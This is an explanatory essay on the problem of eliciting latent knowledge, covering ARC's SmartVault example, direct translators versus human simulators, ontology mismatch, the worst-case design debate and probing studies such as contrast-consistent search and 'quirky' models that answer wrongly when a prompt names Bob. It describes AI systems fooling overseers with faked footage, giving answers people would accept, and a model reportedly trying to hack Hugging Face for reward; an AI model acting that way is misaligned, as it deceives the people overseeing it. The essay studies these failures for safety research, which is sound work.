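# Worst-case assumptions about a model's ontology in eliciting latent knowledge

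## How a model's concepts enter the problem of getting it to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. "Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its standard form in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety. The problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defined it formally and proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on how the system behaves can guarantee an honest system, even when all the training feedback is correct.

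Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce its errors. The concepts a network uses to represent the world (its *ontology*) are whatever helped to reduce those errors, and nobody picks them. Some may be close to human concepts, but others may match nothing that people have a word for. ARC asks that a solution to ELK work however strange the ontology is. Other researchers think this standard is too demanding, or that it directs effort towards models nobody will ever build. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where ontologies enter the problem, which is only after several more ordinary difficulties.

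### The vault and the camera

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, the moving parts that could stop a thief. The owner can watch the camera's footage but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a *predictor*, which takes in the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such footage, scores how good each predicted future looks. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one with the best score.

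A person could follow some of these plans, but many will be too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the predicted video. Suppose one plan keeps the thief out, while another lets him leave with the diamond but first puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both plans produce the same footage and get the same score. If faking the picture is easier than stopping skilled thieves, a powerful search may well settle on the fake. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system could defeat those too, and partly because they dislike people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

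ARC is hopeful because the predictor is accurate. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has gone, the predictor has to take into account the picture in front of the lens. Otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. The evidence is even clearer if the picture later tears and the predictor forecasts the tear. So its computation contains information about the tampering, although the video shows none of it. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge. It relies on informal signs that a model knows a fact, namely that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that this improves the predictions. If people could ask whether the video shows what is really in the room, and get an honest answer, they could reject the bad plans without understanding how the tampering works.

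The natural approach is to attach a second output to the network, called the *reporter*, which takes a question and computes an answer from the predictor's internal activity. People can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that gets these easy questions right will still answer honestly when the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow.

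### Two reporters that agree on every training example

To test that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. It also specifies the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables it depends on. Inference means using the known values, such as the footage so far and the actions taken, to calculate how probable the values of the other variables are.

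Nobody at ARC expects a real network to be this tidy, but the assumption lets them say exactly what a reporter does with the predictor's knowledge. Both nets contain variables for the footage and the actions, but everything in between may differ. For the question "where is the diamond?", the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. A short program can still answer the question by searching the positions for the diamond and checking which of the human's options those coordinates fall under.

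A reporter that works in this way is a *direct translator*. It computes *h* = *f*(*w*), where *w* is the values of the predictor's variables, *h* is the values of the human's variables, and *f* is the function that converts *w* into *h*. In the diamond case *f* is a few lines long, but it may be longer in other cases. ARC admits that it has no general account of what *f* should be, or even of why such a function should always exist.

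The other reporter, the *human simulator*, ignores nearly all of *w*, extracting only the actions and the footage. It then does inference in the human's net, so its answer comes from P(*h* | footage, actions) as a person would calculate it. The human simulator therefore fills in what the human would believe after watching the video, while the direct translator fills in what the human ought to believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

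While the camera works and the diamond is safe, both reporters answer "yes" to "is the diamond still on the pedestal?". Once a thief has taken it and the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator still answers "yes", as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows. Training on human labels cannot distinguish the two, because the people writing the labels would also fall for the fake. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, likewise says of the vault's AI that a million examples of a safe diamond don't settle whether "good" means that the diamond is safe or that people think it is. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator even fits the data better than the direct translator, because it copies the mistake.

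Friedl and colleagues prove that the same gap exists. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports listing temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Its developers can check an answer about rain against the report, but not an answer about sunshine. Their feedback therefore cannot depend on whether the sun shone, and a system that has learnt to give whatever answer the evaluation would accept can do as well in training as one that gives its honest best guess. Questions in this set-up name a variable in the environment, so the gap arises without any assumption about unfamiliar concepts.

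### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests ideas on paper in a game with two roles, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor and the humans might think that could make the strategy fail. The builder says what the reporter should do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can still win the round by showing that the breaker's story is inconsistent or otherwise implausible, but if not, the builder needs a new strategy. Training on easy questions fails this test because it could produce the human simulator.

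The breaker does not have to show that the story is probable. Christiano and colleagues write of the Bayes net example that the strategy is not allowed to fail if the predictor happens to work this way, "regardless of how likely that is". In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) aims for a method for which he cannot tell any plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction.

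To show that a proposal fails, the breaker must meet a demanding standard. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved. Requiring a clear error limits the game to central cases. Someone who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has plainly stolen it, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces it atom by atom with fresh carbon over many years has stolen it. The best evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

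ARC calls this restricted goal *narrow elicitation*. The reporter has to be right only about questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. It need not teach anyone a new concept or settle a philosophical puzzle. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes if nothing has happened to the chair, whatever philosophers may say about identity over time, and no if somebody has swapped it for a lookalike.

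The restriction permits quite incomplete answers. ARC imagines a man called Bob with tiny machines in his brain. When someone asks him for a random number, the machines tip him towards 7. A reporter may attribute his answer to chance, because the human's own picture of the event contained no better explanation. But if the machines make Bob say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the reporter may not claim that he says it because he learnt it at school. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such modest answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, since people who can find out whether they are safe and undeceived can leave the harder questions to their future selves. ARC therefore asks only for modest answers, but it requires them from a wide range of models.

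### From better labels to lost concepts

To make labellers harder to fool, the builder could have an operator plan the tampering and then write the label. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a person who checks all hundred. This reporter passes every test but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows, such as a way of corrupting memory through the behaviour of transistors.

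So the builder tries to expand what humans know. AI assistants could run experiments, find arguments and explain the results, under schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, or amplification, in which people with AI assistants break a hard question into easier ones. ARC grants for the sake of argument that all of this works and that the assistants are honest. It objects that the predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, and that reaching the same knowledge by steps people understand could take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more computation to train.

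This objection also assumes that a solution must be *competitive*, meaning that it adds only a little to the computation needed to train the model without it. ARC expects that with enough time or enough AI help, people could eventually understand whatever the predictor understands. The breaker only needs a case where reaching that understanding would take more computation than a competitive solution allows.

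If gradient descent is the cheaper way to find good models of the world, people might use it to find one for themselves. That is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, while in the new, unlabelled ones some stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". Imitative generalization searches instead for a set of instructions, *m*, that makes this sum as large as possible:

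log prior(*m*) + Σ log likelihood(label | photograph, *m*)

The prior is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any data. The likelihood is how probable people would think each label if they followed the instructions. Separate networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so the search can run without a person at every step. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a lot of white at the bottom" account for the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, so the search selects it. People then use it to label the huskies on grass.

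Instead of text, the instructions could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. This would suit knowledge that is hard to put into words. Barnes leaves open whether every network's knowledge has a version that people can understand.

In the vault example, the search is for the change to the human's own Bayes net that lets people predict the footage best. The builder hopes this change will be an addition, such as a good account of transistors, that leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. ARC replies that the best net may contain neither. It may also keep the old names but change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. A person using such a net could predict the footage very well and have no idea how to say whether the diamond is in the room. The rest of ARC's argument depends on this *ontology mismatch*.

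Christiano describes how this could happen. Suppose the most accurate model describes the world in atoms, and the recorded video can easily be read off the atoms. Any set of instructions that predicts the video must then include the facts about atoms. Adding a statement of which arrangements of atoms make up a diamond doesn't improve any prediction. Like any added claim, it slightly lowers the prior probability of the whole set, so the search is more likely to leave it out.

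Christiano acknowledges that the story fails as told, because a computer cannot run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He keeps a weaker version of the story, in which a real model would have to take shortcuts, but those shortcuts might still be at a lower level than human concepts, or simply be alien to people, and the same difficulty would return. This version is vaguer and rests on Christiano's judgement that nothing known about machine learning rules it out. He offers it partly to show how broadly he is willing to interpret the word "plausible".

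People holding such a net could still make some progress in understanding it. Christiano and colleagues compare them to people who receive the code of our universe from the aliens simulating it, along with a computer to run it on. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules, but with the running program to study, people might find much sooner which parts of it correspond to tables and persons. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a procedure that would do this for any net the breaker puts forward, and it has none. A naive search for a mapping that fits the labelled answers can turn up the human simulator again. *ARC's first technical report*, the short notice that announced the work, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

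### The requirement, and three claims it is easy to run together

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that gets an AI to "report what it knows no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure). In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a strategy to cope with "arbitrarily severe" mismatches between the predictor's net and the human's, so that even specifying the direct translation could be very complex. The predictor's net could be arbitrarily larger than the human's, and a single human variable could depend on a constant fraction of it. Entrants could instead argue that these conditions were impossible to meet or inconsistent with one another. ARC received 197 proposals and published counterexamples to the main families among them.

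The disputed requirement is therefore that a method answer narrow questions correctly, using a competitive amount of resources, for every predictor that training could plausibly produce. There are three different claims about this requirement.

Christiano and colleagues hold that alien ontologies are *possible*, meaning that training could produce a predictor whose variables have no short or recognisable relation to human concepts. They point to the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal computations but could not understand many others. This is fair evidence that researchers didn't know how the models worked, but weaker evidence that the models' concepts were alien, because a computation that nobody has yet understood may turn out to be a familiar one.

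ARC does not claim that alien ontologies are *likely*. It wrote in its prize announcement that the hard cases "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues think the textbook mismatch, in which an AI thinks in atoms and people think in solid objects, is fairly unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, where a model relies on regularities that nobody would recognise as abstractions. They also call it plausible that AI systems will think in largely familiar terms, and they could not say whether finding the correspondence between ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

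The last claim, which ARC does assert, is that researchers should *design for* alien ontologies. Its main reason is that a method that depends on convenient facts about today's models could stop working, with little warning, as models grow more capable. Someone could agree with ARC about design while doubting that such ontologies will ever appear, or think them fairly probable but reject the requirement because no method could meet it. Measurements of how closely a network's concepts match human ones are direct evidence of how likely alien ontologies are. Deciding whether to design for them also requires judging how bad a rare failure would be and what researchers would give up to prepare for it.

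## The case for requiring a method to work whatever the model learns

ARC designs for alien ontologies mainly because a method that keeps an AI system of roughly human ability honest may not keep working for long, and Christiano and colleagues fear that researchers would then have too little time to invent another. They give the example of methods that rely on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, which could work well for years and then fail quickly once systems pass human ability in the areas that matter. The failure would also be hard to study beforehand, because the models that would show it might not exist yet.

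The faster AI improves, the less time researchers would have to replace a method that stops working. In a 2021 podcast interview with AI researcher Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI systems that double people's output from systems that make human labour obsolete. If he was right, researchers whose method failed midway through that period might have a year or two to replace it.

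ARC also worried that clear warnings might not come until the danger was close. Some warning signs have since appeared, so the case for preparing early now rests more on the lack of time. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that current models already take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks, such as a model trying to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. He would not bet on such failures showing how to fix the problem, because a model that tried to seize power might be doing much the same thing with more ability. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and he expects that delaying development would then gain months or years.

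### Not depending on facts about networks

Most techniques for keeping AI systems honest depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how that changes as the networks get larger. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he wants a method that prevents serious deception whatever those facts turn out to be. With such a method, a surprise about what large networks learn would do no harm.

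He thinks such a method may exist because serious deception is so far from anything a developer wants. He compares such deception to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer has started sending every keystroke to a stranger. He thinks careful programmers should be able to prevent that, however compression works. But he sees no reason why anyone should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case.

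Some readers objected that optimising for almost any goal produces deception by default, and that nobody could yet write the code to avoid it. Christiano accepted that deception might be the default without extensive countermeasures, just as insecurity is in software. He also said that a failure isn't easy to avoid just because it is so clearly unwanted. His intuition is therefore a reason to look for such a method, but only weak evidence that one exists.

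ARC wants a method that works even for AI systems with incomprehensible pictures of the world. Developers could avoid the difficulty by refusing to build such systems, or by using gradient descent only for narrow tasks. ARC doesn't rely on this because, if broad, incomprehensible models turn out to be extremely useful, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them and may deploy them despite the risk. ARC wants to remove that incentive by making a safe version that is competitive.

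### What is easier on paper

ARC accepts that its requirement may be impossible to meet, but argues that a worst-case method might be easier to look for than one that merely works in practice. Thinking of one way a strategy could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in a real network. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study problems that would only appear in models more capable than today's. And because a worst-case method has to work in extreme and simple cases too, researchers can choose the cases that are easiest to analyse.

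In one of ARC's simple cases, the entire physical world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, with fixed rules that determine every cell's next state from its neighbours. The predictor knows the rules and tracks the cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain the changing counts by imagining objects, such as one that stays still and one that moves diagonally.

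To say whether an object is at a given place, the direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object. The human simulator only needs to store how people expect objects to behave. As objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion, while the description of their behaviour grows more slowly. With large enough objects, the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, can therefore be more complicated than the human simulator. ARC could conclude without training anything that a training method that favours simple reporters would choose the human simulator in that case.

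One commenter on *My research methodology* doubted that any of this makes the task easier. A researcher may find one failure story quickly, but to claim success they have to rule out every plausible one, which seems to require understanding how the method behaves in general. The commenter also worried that solutions found in toy cases would work only in toy cases. Both points are fair, because working on paper is a fast way to reject methods but a much weaker way to confirm them. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, along with some years of unsuccessful searching for a failure story, followed by practical work that could exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

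Christiano and colleagues think the search would be useful even if it failed. Some people expect that getting honest answers from AI systems will be easy in practice. With a clear account of where the best strategies break, they would know what to watch for in real models. Others hope that weaker AI systems, whose work people can still follow, will solve the problem before anyone builds stronger ones. They would learn how far to trust techniques such as debate. If every method failed, Christiano would try to combine the failures into an explanation of why the problem is so hard or what extra assumption about the world would make it solvable, which he would also count as a kind of success.

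These are good reasons to look hard for failures, but weaker reasons for the requirement itself. A researcher could learn all of this and still accept a method whose only known failures are far-fetched.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Christiano explained to Filan why the standard example of an ontology mismatch, an AI that represents the world as atoms, could be dangerous. If someone asks such a model for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, it can search for that action directly. It can't search directly for actions that make people happy, because it has no variable for people or happiness. It could still talk about happiness, because it can predict what people would say and what a camera would show. A search for plans that score well on its answers would find plans that put happy people on camera.

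Christiano and colleagues think this mismatch is unlikely, and they expect it would be one of the easier cases. Scientists who develop a deeper theory can track how the new structures give rise to the old ones, as they did when they explained heat by the motion of molecules. Ordinary science may find the better model more efficiently than gradient descent in this case, and it would supply the translation too. ARC adds that a suitable penalty during training would probably pick out the right translation. The Game of Life case shows that a penalty on complexity alone would not always be suitable.

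An AI might also use higher-level concepts that people lack. ARC imagines one that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without considering what any particular person wants or believes. Those principles should imply what individuals will do, and the AI would be good at predicting what they say. But a reporter trained on questions about individuals might learn only to predict how people would answer those questions. ARC doesn't say how likely this is.

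Christiano and colleagues guess at what the messy mismatches they fear most might look like. Rules of thumb about how to reason might be so mixed up with beliefs about the world that nobody could separate them. Or a model might reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no levels. They admit that such descriptions are of limited use, because they are mainly concerned about models that people have no good language for.

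ARC thinks the case it can analyse most precisely is unlikely, and it can hardly describe the case it fears most. Solving the physics case would not show that a method could handle a messy model. Christiano acknowledged to Filan that basically every example he can describe in a few words is a very unrealistic account of how a deep neural network works.

The worry about messy models comes largely from ignorance about how AI will think, and ARC presents it that way. Christiano and colleagues suspect that optimistic stories in which AI thinks in familiar ways show a lack of imagination, but they also call those stories plausible and say they don't know enough to be confident. This ignorance gives little basis for estimating how common alien ontologies will be, but it is a better reason not to rely entirely on their absence.

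### When a failure story counts

Christiano told Filan that a failure story consists of a sketch of a program that a network might have learnt, a simple world in which that program does well, and an assumption about gradient descent. Often the assumption is that gradient descent could find the simplest program that achieves a given training error. The assumption only has to be consistent with what researchers already know. Christiano said he was "pretty lax" about plausibility at this stage, because he hoped for a method so good that it would be hard to tell even a wild story about how it fails.

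Some stories are still too far-fetched to count. ARC ignores a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", because it expects ordinary measures against overfitting to prevent that behavior. In *My research methodology*, Christiano also excludes stories that depend on the model being too weak to speak a language or to understand roughly what people want. When a story contradicts something he knows about the world, he drops it and tries to state exactly which fact ruled it out, so that it's clear what the method relies on.

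His story about low-level physics went through this test. In the story, imitative generalization settles on a model of atoms that doesn't mention diamonds. Suppose a dictionary that translates atoms into diamonds would take another 1,000 bits to write down, and each extra bit lowers the log prior by one unit. Including the dictionary would lower the log prior by 1,000 units without raising the log likelihood, so the search leaves it out.

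The first version failed the test because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates. To follow every atom, it would have to record each of its own atoms while using those same atoms to store the record and do the calculations.

Christiano fixed the story by letting the model take shortcuts but still use concepts unfamiliar to people. A dictionary translating those concepts into human terms would again take extra resources and might not improve the predictions. He found no contradiction in this version and concluded that it could probably happen.

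The repair weakens the story more than it may seem to. In the original version, the model made all its predictions from atoms, so it certainly contained no variable for diamonds. A model that needs shortcuts might well use "diamond" as one, depending on which shortcuts are worth having. The repaired story leaves that open, and it hasn't been ruled out partly because nobody knows the answer. A better understanding of what networks learn could still rule it out, and ARC's rules allow for that.

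Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to stop and look for a new method. Shah's example was amplification. Early critics had pointed out that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah asked what had changed, since Christiano later moved on from amplification because of an objection that looked to Shah like a more general form of the same one.

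Christiano answered that he treats a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar. He doubted that he had ever been unable to tell such a story about amplification. Yet until the middle of 2017 he had thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes, and he saw no clean line between changing a method a great deal and replacing it. He applied the low bar when deciding whether a method counted as solved, but relied on his own judgement about how long a broken method was worth repairing.

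Another commenter asked how strict the standard was meant to be. A developer could stop once failure no longer seemed the most likely outcome, once no plausible failure was left, or once no logically and physically possible failure was left. Christiano didn't see much difference between the last two, because plausibility comes in degrees and he would want to keep going until the remaining failure stories were obviously absurd. The commenter's strictest standard was a positive argument, from concrete and very probable premises, that the method will not fail. Christiano regarded that as a further step, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory by then. He saw a precedent in early cryptography, when people told informal stories about how a secret might leak before they had exact definitions of security.

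### Whether simple models are a fair test

Many people object that real networks do not simulate atoms or derive conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but replies that powerful networks will probably still take steps that resemble logical deduction, Bayesian updating and modelling physics at some level of detail. If a method fails on a model that does only one of these things, he doubts that it will work on a model that mixes them all. Although a bigger and messier network is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, it is less likely to be easy to understand throughout.

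Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about Bayes nets. They would find it odd if a reporter could be honest about a messy predictor but not about a tidy one. They allow that messiness could let a method work at larger scales before it fails. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works until a tidy Bayes net has a billion parameters. In a realistic network, it might work until there are a trillion, because most of those parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

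This argument is strong for methods that have to get every part of the predictor right. If part of a real network works like a Bayes net, and that part contains the answer to a question, a method that cannot handle Bayes nets will probably answer incorrectly. The argument is much weaker for a method that works *because* the predictor is complicated. Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that he had not seen any method like that. ARC's report on ELK, published later the same year, contains something close to one.

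The idea is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, so many small changes to the predictor would make its answers meaningless. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with a huge number of predictors. A penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with would count against the human simulator.

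The breaker responds with a reporter that memorises the predictor. It simulates a human when paired with that predictor and outputs nonsense with any other. Because this reporter works with only one predictor, it avoids the penalty. But it has to store a description of the predictor, so it can be simple only if that description is short. A simulation of physics can have a short description even when it contains a vast number of atoms, because the same few laws apply to all of them.

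A messy predictor would take far more space to memorise than a tidy one, so the penalty might work better on it. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in the approach when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they say seems to be the typical case. They note that their own counterexample has a weakness, because a predictor based on physics also needs a long description of how the world starts out, including all its information about human psychology. They still don't believe the approach solves the problem, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

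A method that fails on a simple model may still work on a complex one if it failed because the simple model lacked something that every realistic network has. Requiring methods to work whatever the model learns could then lead researchers to reject one that would have worked.

ARC limits this drawback by keeping its rejected methods for emergencies. If someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, including this one. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter's output indicated tampering. They think this might work in practice for mismatched ontologies, but they would not call it a solution.

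### What ARC expected in 2021

In the ELK report, Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors held different views. In *My research methodology*, he had given a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of serious deception, a broader goal than ELK. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter.

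Many people told him that these numbers were far too optimistic, and he admitted that they came largely from a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One of these intuitions was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one. Worst-case alignment seemed to him more like those problems than like a messy practical one. He acknowledged the important difference that nobody had stated the alignment problem precisely or said exactly what makes a story plausible.

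Christiano told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether the theoretical work was going anywhere, and could wind it down if it wasn't. No worst-case solution to ELK has appeared since. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued working on theory but changed its approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

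In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. This figure is for a particular research programme with a deadline, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% he once gave for ELK. He now describes ARC's work as the most promising single backup plan in case more ordinary methods fail. He wants people to start on it early because he expects that, by the time those methods fail, immediate threats will take up much of the attention a new approach would need.

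## The case for designing around the models that training actually produces

ARC admits that its requirement may be impossible to meet. Critics start from this admission and argue that most worst-case assumptions make a machine learning problem entirely impossible. Assumptions based on how networks actually behave demand less, and many of them may still hold for human-level AI. Critics can make a worst-case assumption occasionally, but they need a good reason to accept the extra difficulty.

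The objection is based on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on new cases when we average over every pattern the data could follow. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions and must now answer four new ones. If any pattern is possible, the correct answers could come out in sixteen ways. Whatever the learner answers, it will get two right on average across the sixteen, and all four wrong in one of them. Learning works in practice because the patterns in real data are not arbitrary, and successful methods are built on that assumption.

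Christiano accepts that nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but he thinks it is sensible to aim for low *regret* in the worst case. Regret is how much worse a method does than the best of some set of alternatives. For example, if a learner can use the predictions of ten forecasters, known algorithms ensure that in the long run it does almost as well on average as the best of them, whatever happens. If all ten predict badly, the learner will too, but its regret will still be low. Christiano hopes that preventing an AI from deliberately killing people is a similarly sensible goal, though he doesn't claim to know that it is feasible.

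ELK resembles a regret problem because the reporter only has to pass on what the predictor already knows, so a world that nobody could predict doesn't count against it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ARC's requirement is impossible, but it does cause a problem at a later step. The training examples can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so a method has to assume something about how predictors store their knowledge. ARC would like to assume very little, but an assumption weak enough to hold for every plausible predictor may be too weak to favour the direct translator.

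Requiring a method to be good enough only on average also leaves more methods to choose from, since every method that is good enough in the worst case meets this standard, and so do some that aren't. Christiano himself agrees that problems are generally easiest to work on when they already exist and researchers can check whether they have solved them.

### A few features that behave like truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a language model's knowledge in its *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and trained their method without giving it any correct answers.

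The method, contrast-consistent search, starts by writing out two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and the other "no". A *probe*, a simple formula applied to the activations, gives each version a probability of being true. Call these *p*₁ and *p*₂. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible across many questions:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

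The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. It is 0.25 for two outputs of 0.5, but only 0.0025 for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05. Neither term determines which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers usually use some labelled examples to find out.

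Burns and colleagues found that this method was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also kept working in some cases where they had prompted the model to give false answers.

Burns didn't aim for a worst-case solution, and he suspected that getting honest answers from very capable models might even require relying on the convenient structure that networks happen to have. A passage that has been true so far will probably stay true, so a model that tracks truth should predict text better. Networks often store useful features in a simple form, sometimes as a single direction in activation space. Few other features share truth's logical structure.

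A model that knew far more than people would probably also represent what people *say* is true, because it learns from human text. But Burns doubts that it would represent many other features like this. Whether Bill Gates would believe each sentence, for example, is of little use to the model unless somebody asks. A search for every feature with the right logical structure might therefore find only a few. Burns usually imagines needing one to three more bits of information to identify the model's own beliefs, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. He thinks even 1,024 candidates might not be much worse.

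Researchers could tell the two features apart by testing them on questions that no human can answer. On those questions, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. The test wouldn't work on the vault question itself, because a person who has watched the faked footage is confident that the diamond is safe. But researchers could run it on other questions where people are unsure, provided that the model uses the same two features for those questions and for the vault.

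Christiano pointed out that the plan depends on how simply a model stores the truth. He agreed that if truth is a single direction, an honest reporter is much simpler than almost any of the cheating reporters ARC had described. Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that a superhuman language model would represent truth much as current models do, or that developers could easily make it do so. Christiano thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time past human level. So they disagreed less about what networks will probably learn than about whether a safety method should rely on it.

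Burns also thought the plan could fail if a model represented something without connecting it to language, much as the game-playing system MuZero has superhuman concepts but no words for them. He guessed, too, that the models of 2022 might have no truth-like feature except "what a human would say is true", in which case his probe had found the feature that a human simulator would use.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* contains a more damaging criticism, a proof that a probe can pass the consistency test without tracking knowledge. The probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a river. It could give the "yes" version of every river question a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never close to 0.5, so the probe gets a perfect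 score without carrying any information about the answers.

A real probe can do this only if the network stores the property in a form that the probe can read. But in several of the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods picked up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. This is a serious problem for Burns's argument, which requires that few features pass the test.

Researchers have still continued to work on methods that don't use human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, describes a new algorithm for bringing out skills that a language model already has. The algorithm is competitive with training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking mathematical solutions and judging how helpful a reply is.

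### Models that give wrong answers on cue

A probe that agrees with a truthful model might be tracking the truth or just the model's output. To separate the two, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight language models with twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

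In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation in ELK. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance it had recovered:

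(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, which is the floor, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than the ones it had trained on.

Contrast-consistent search did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained, as its inventors intended, on all the questions without labels. Its one advantage was that it rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers. Ordinary probes sometimes did so in the later layers, so researchers had to choose the layer for those probes carefully.

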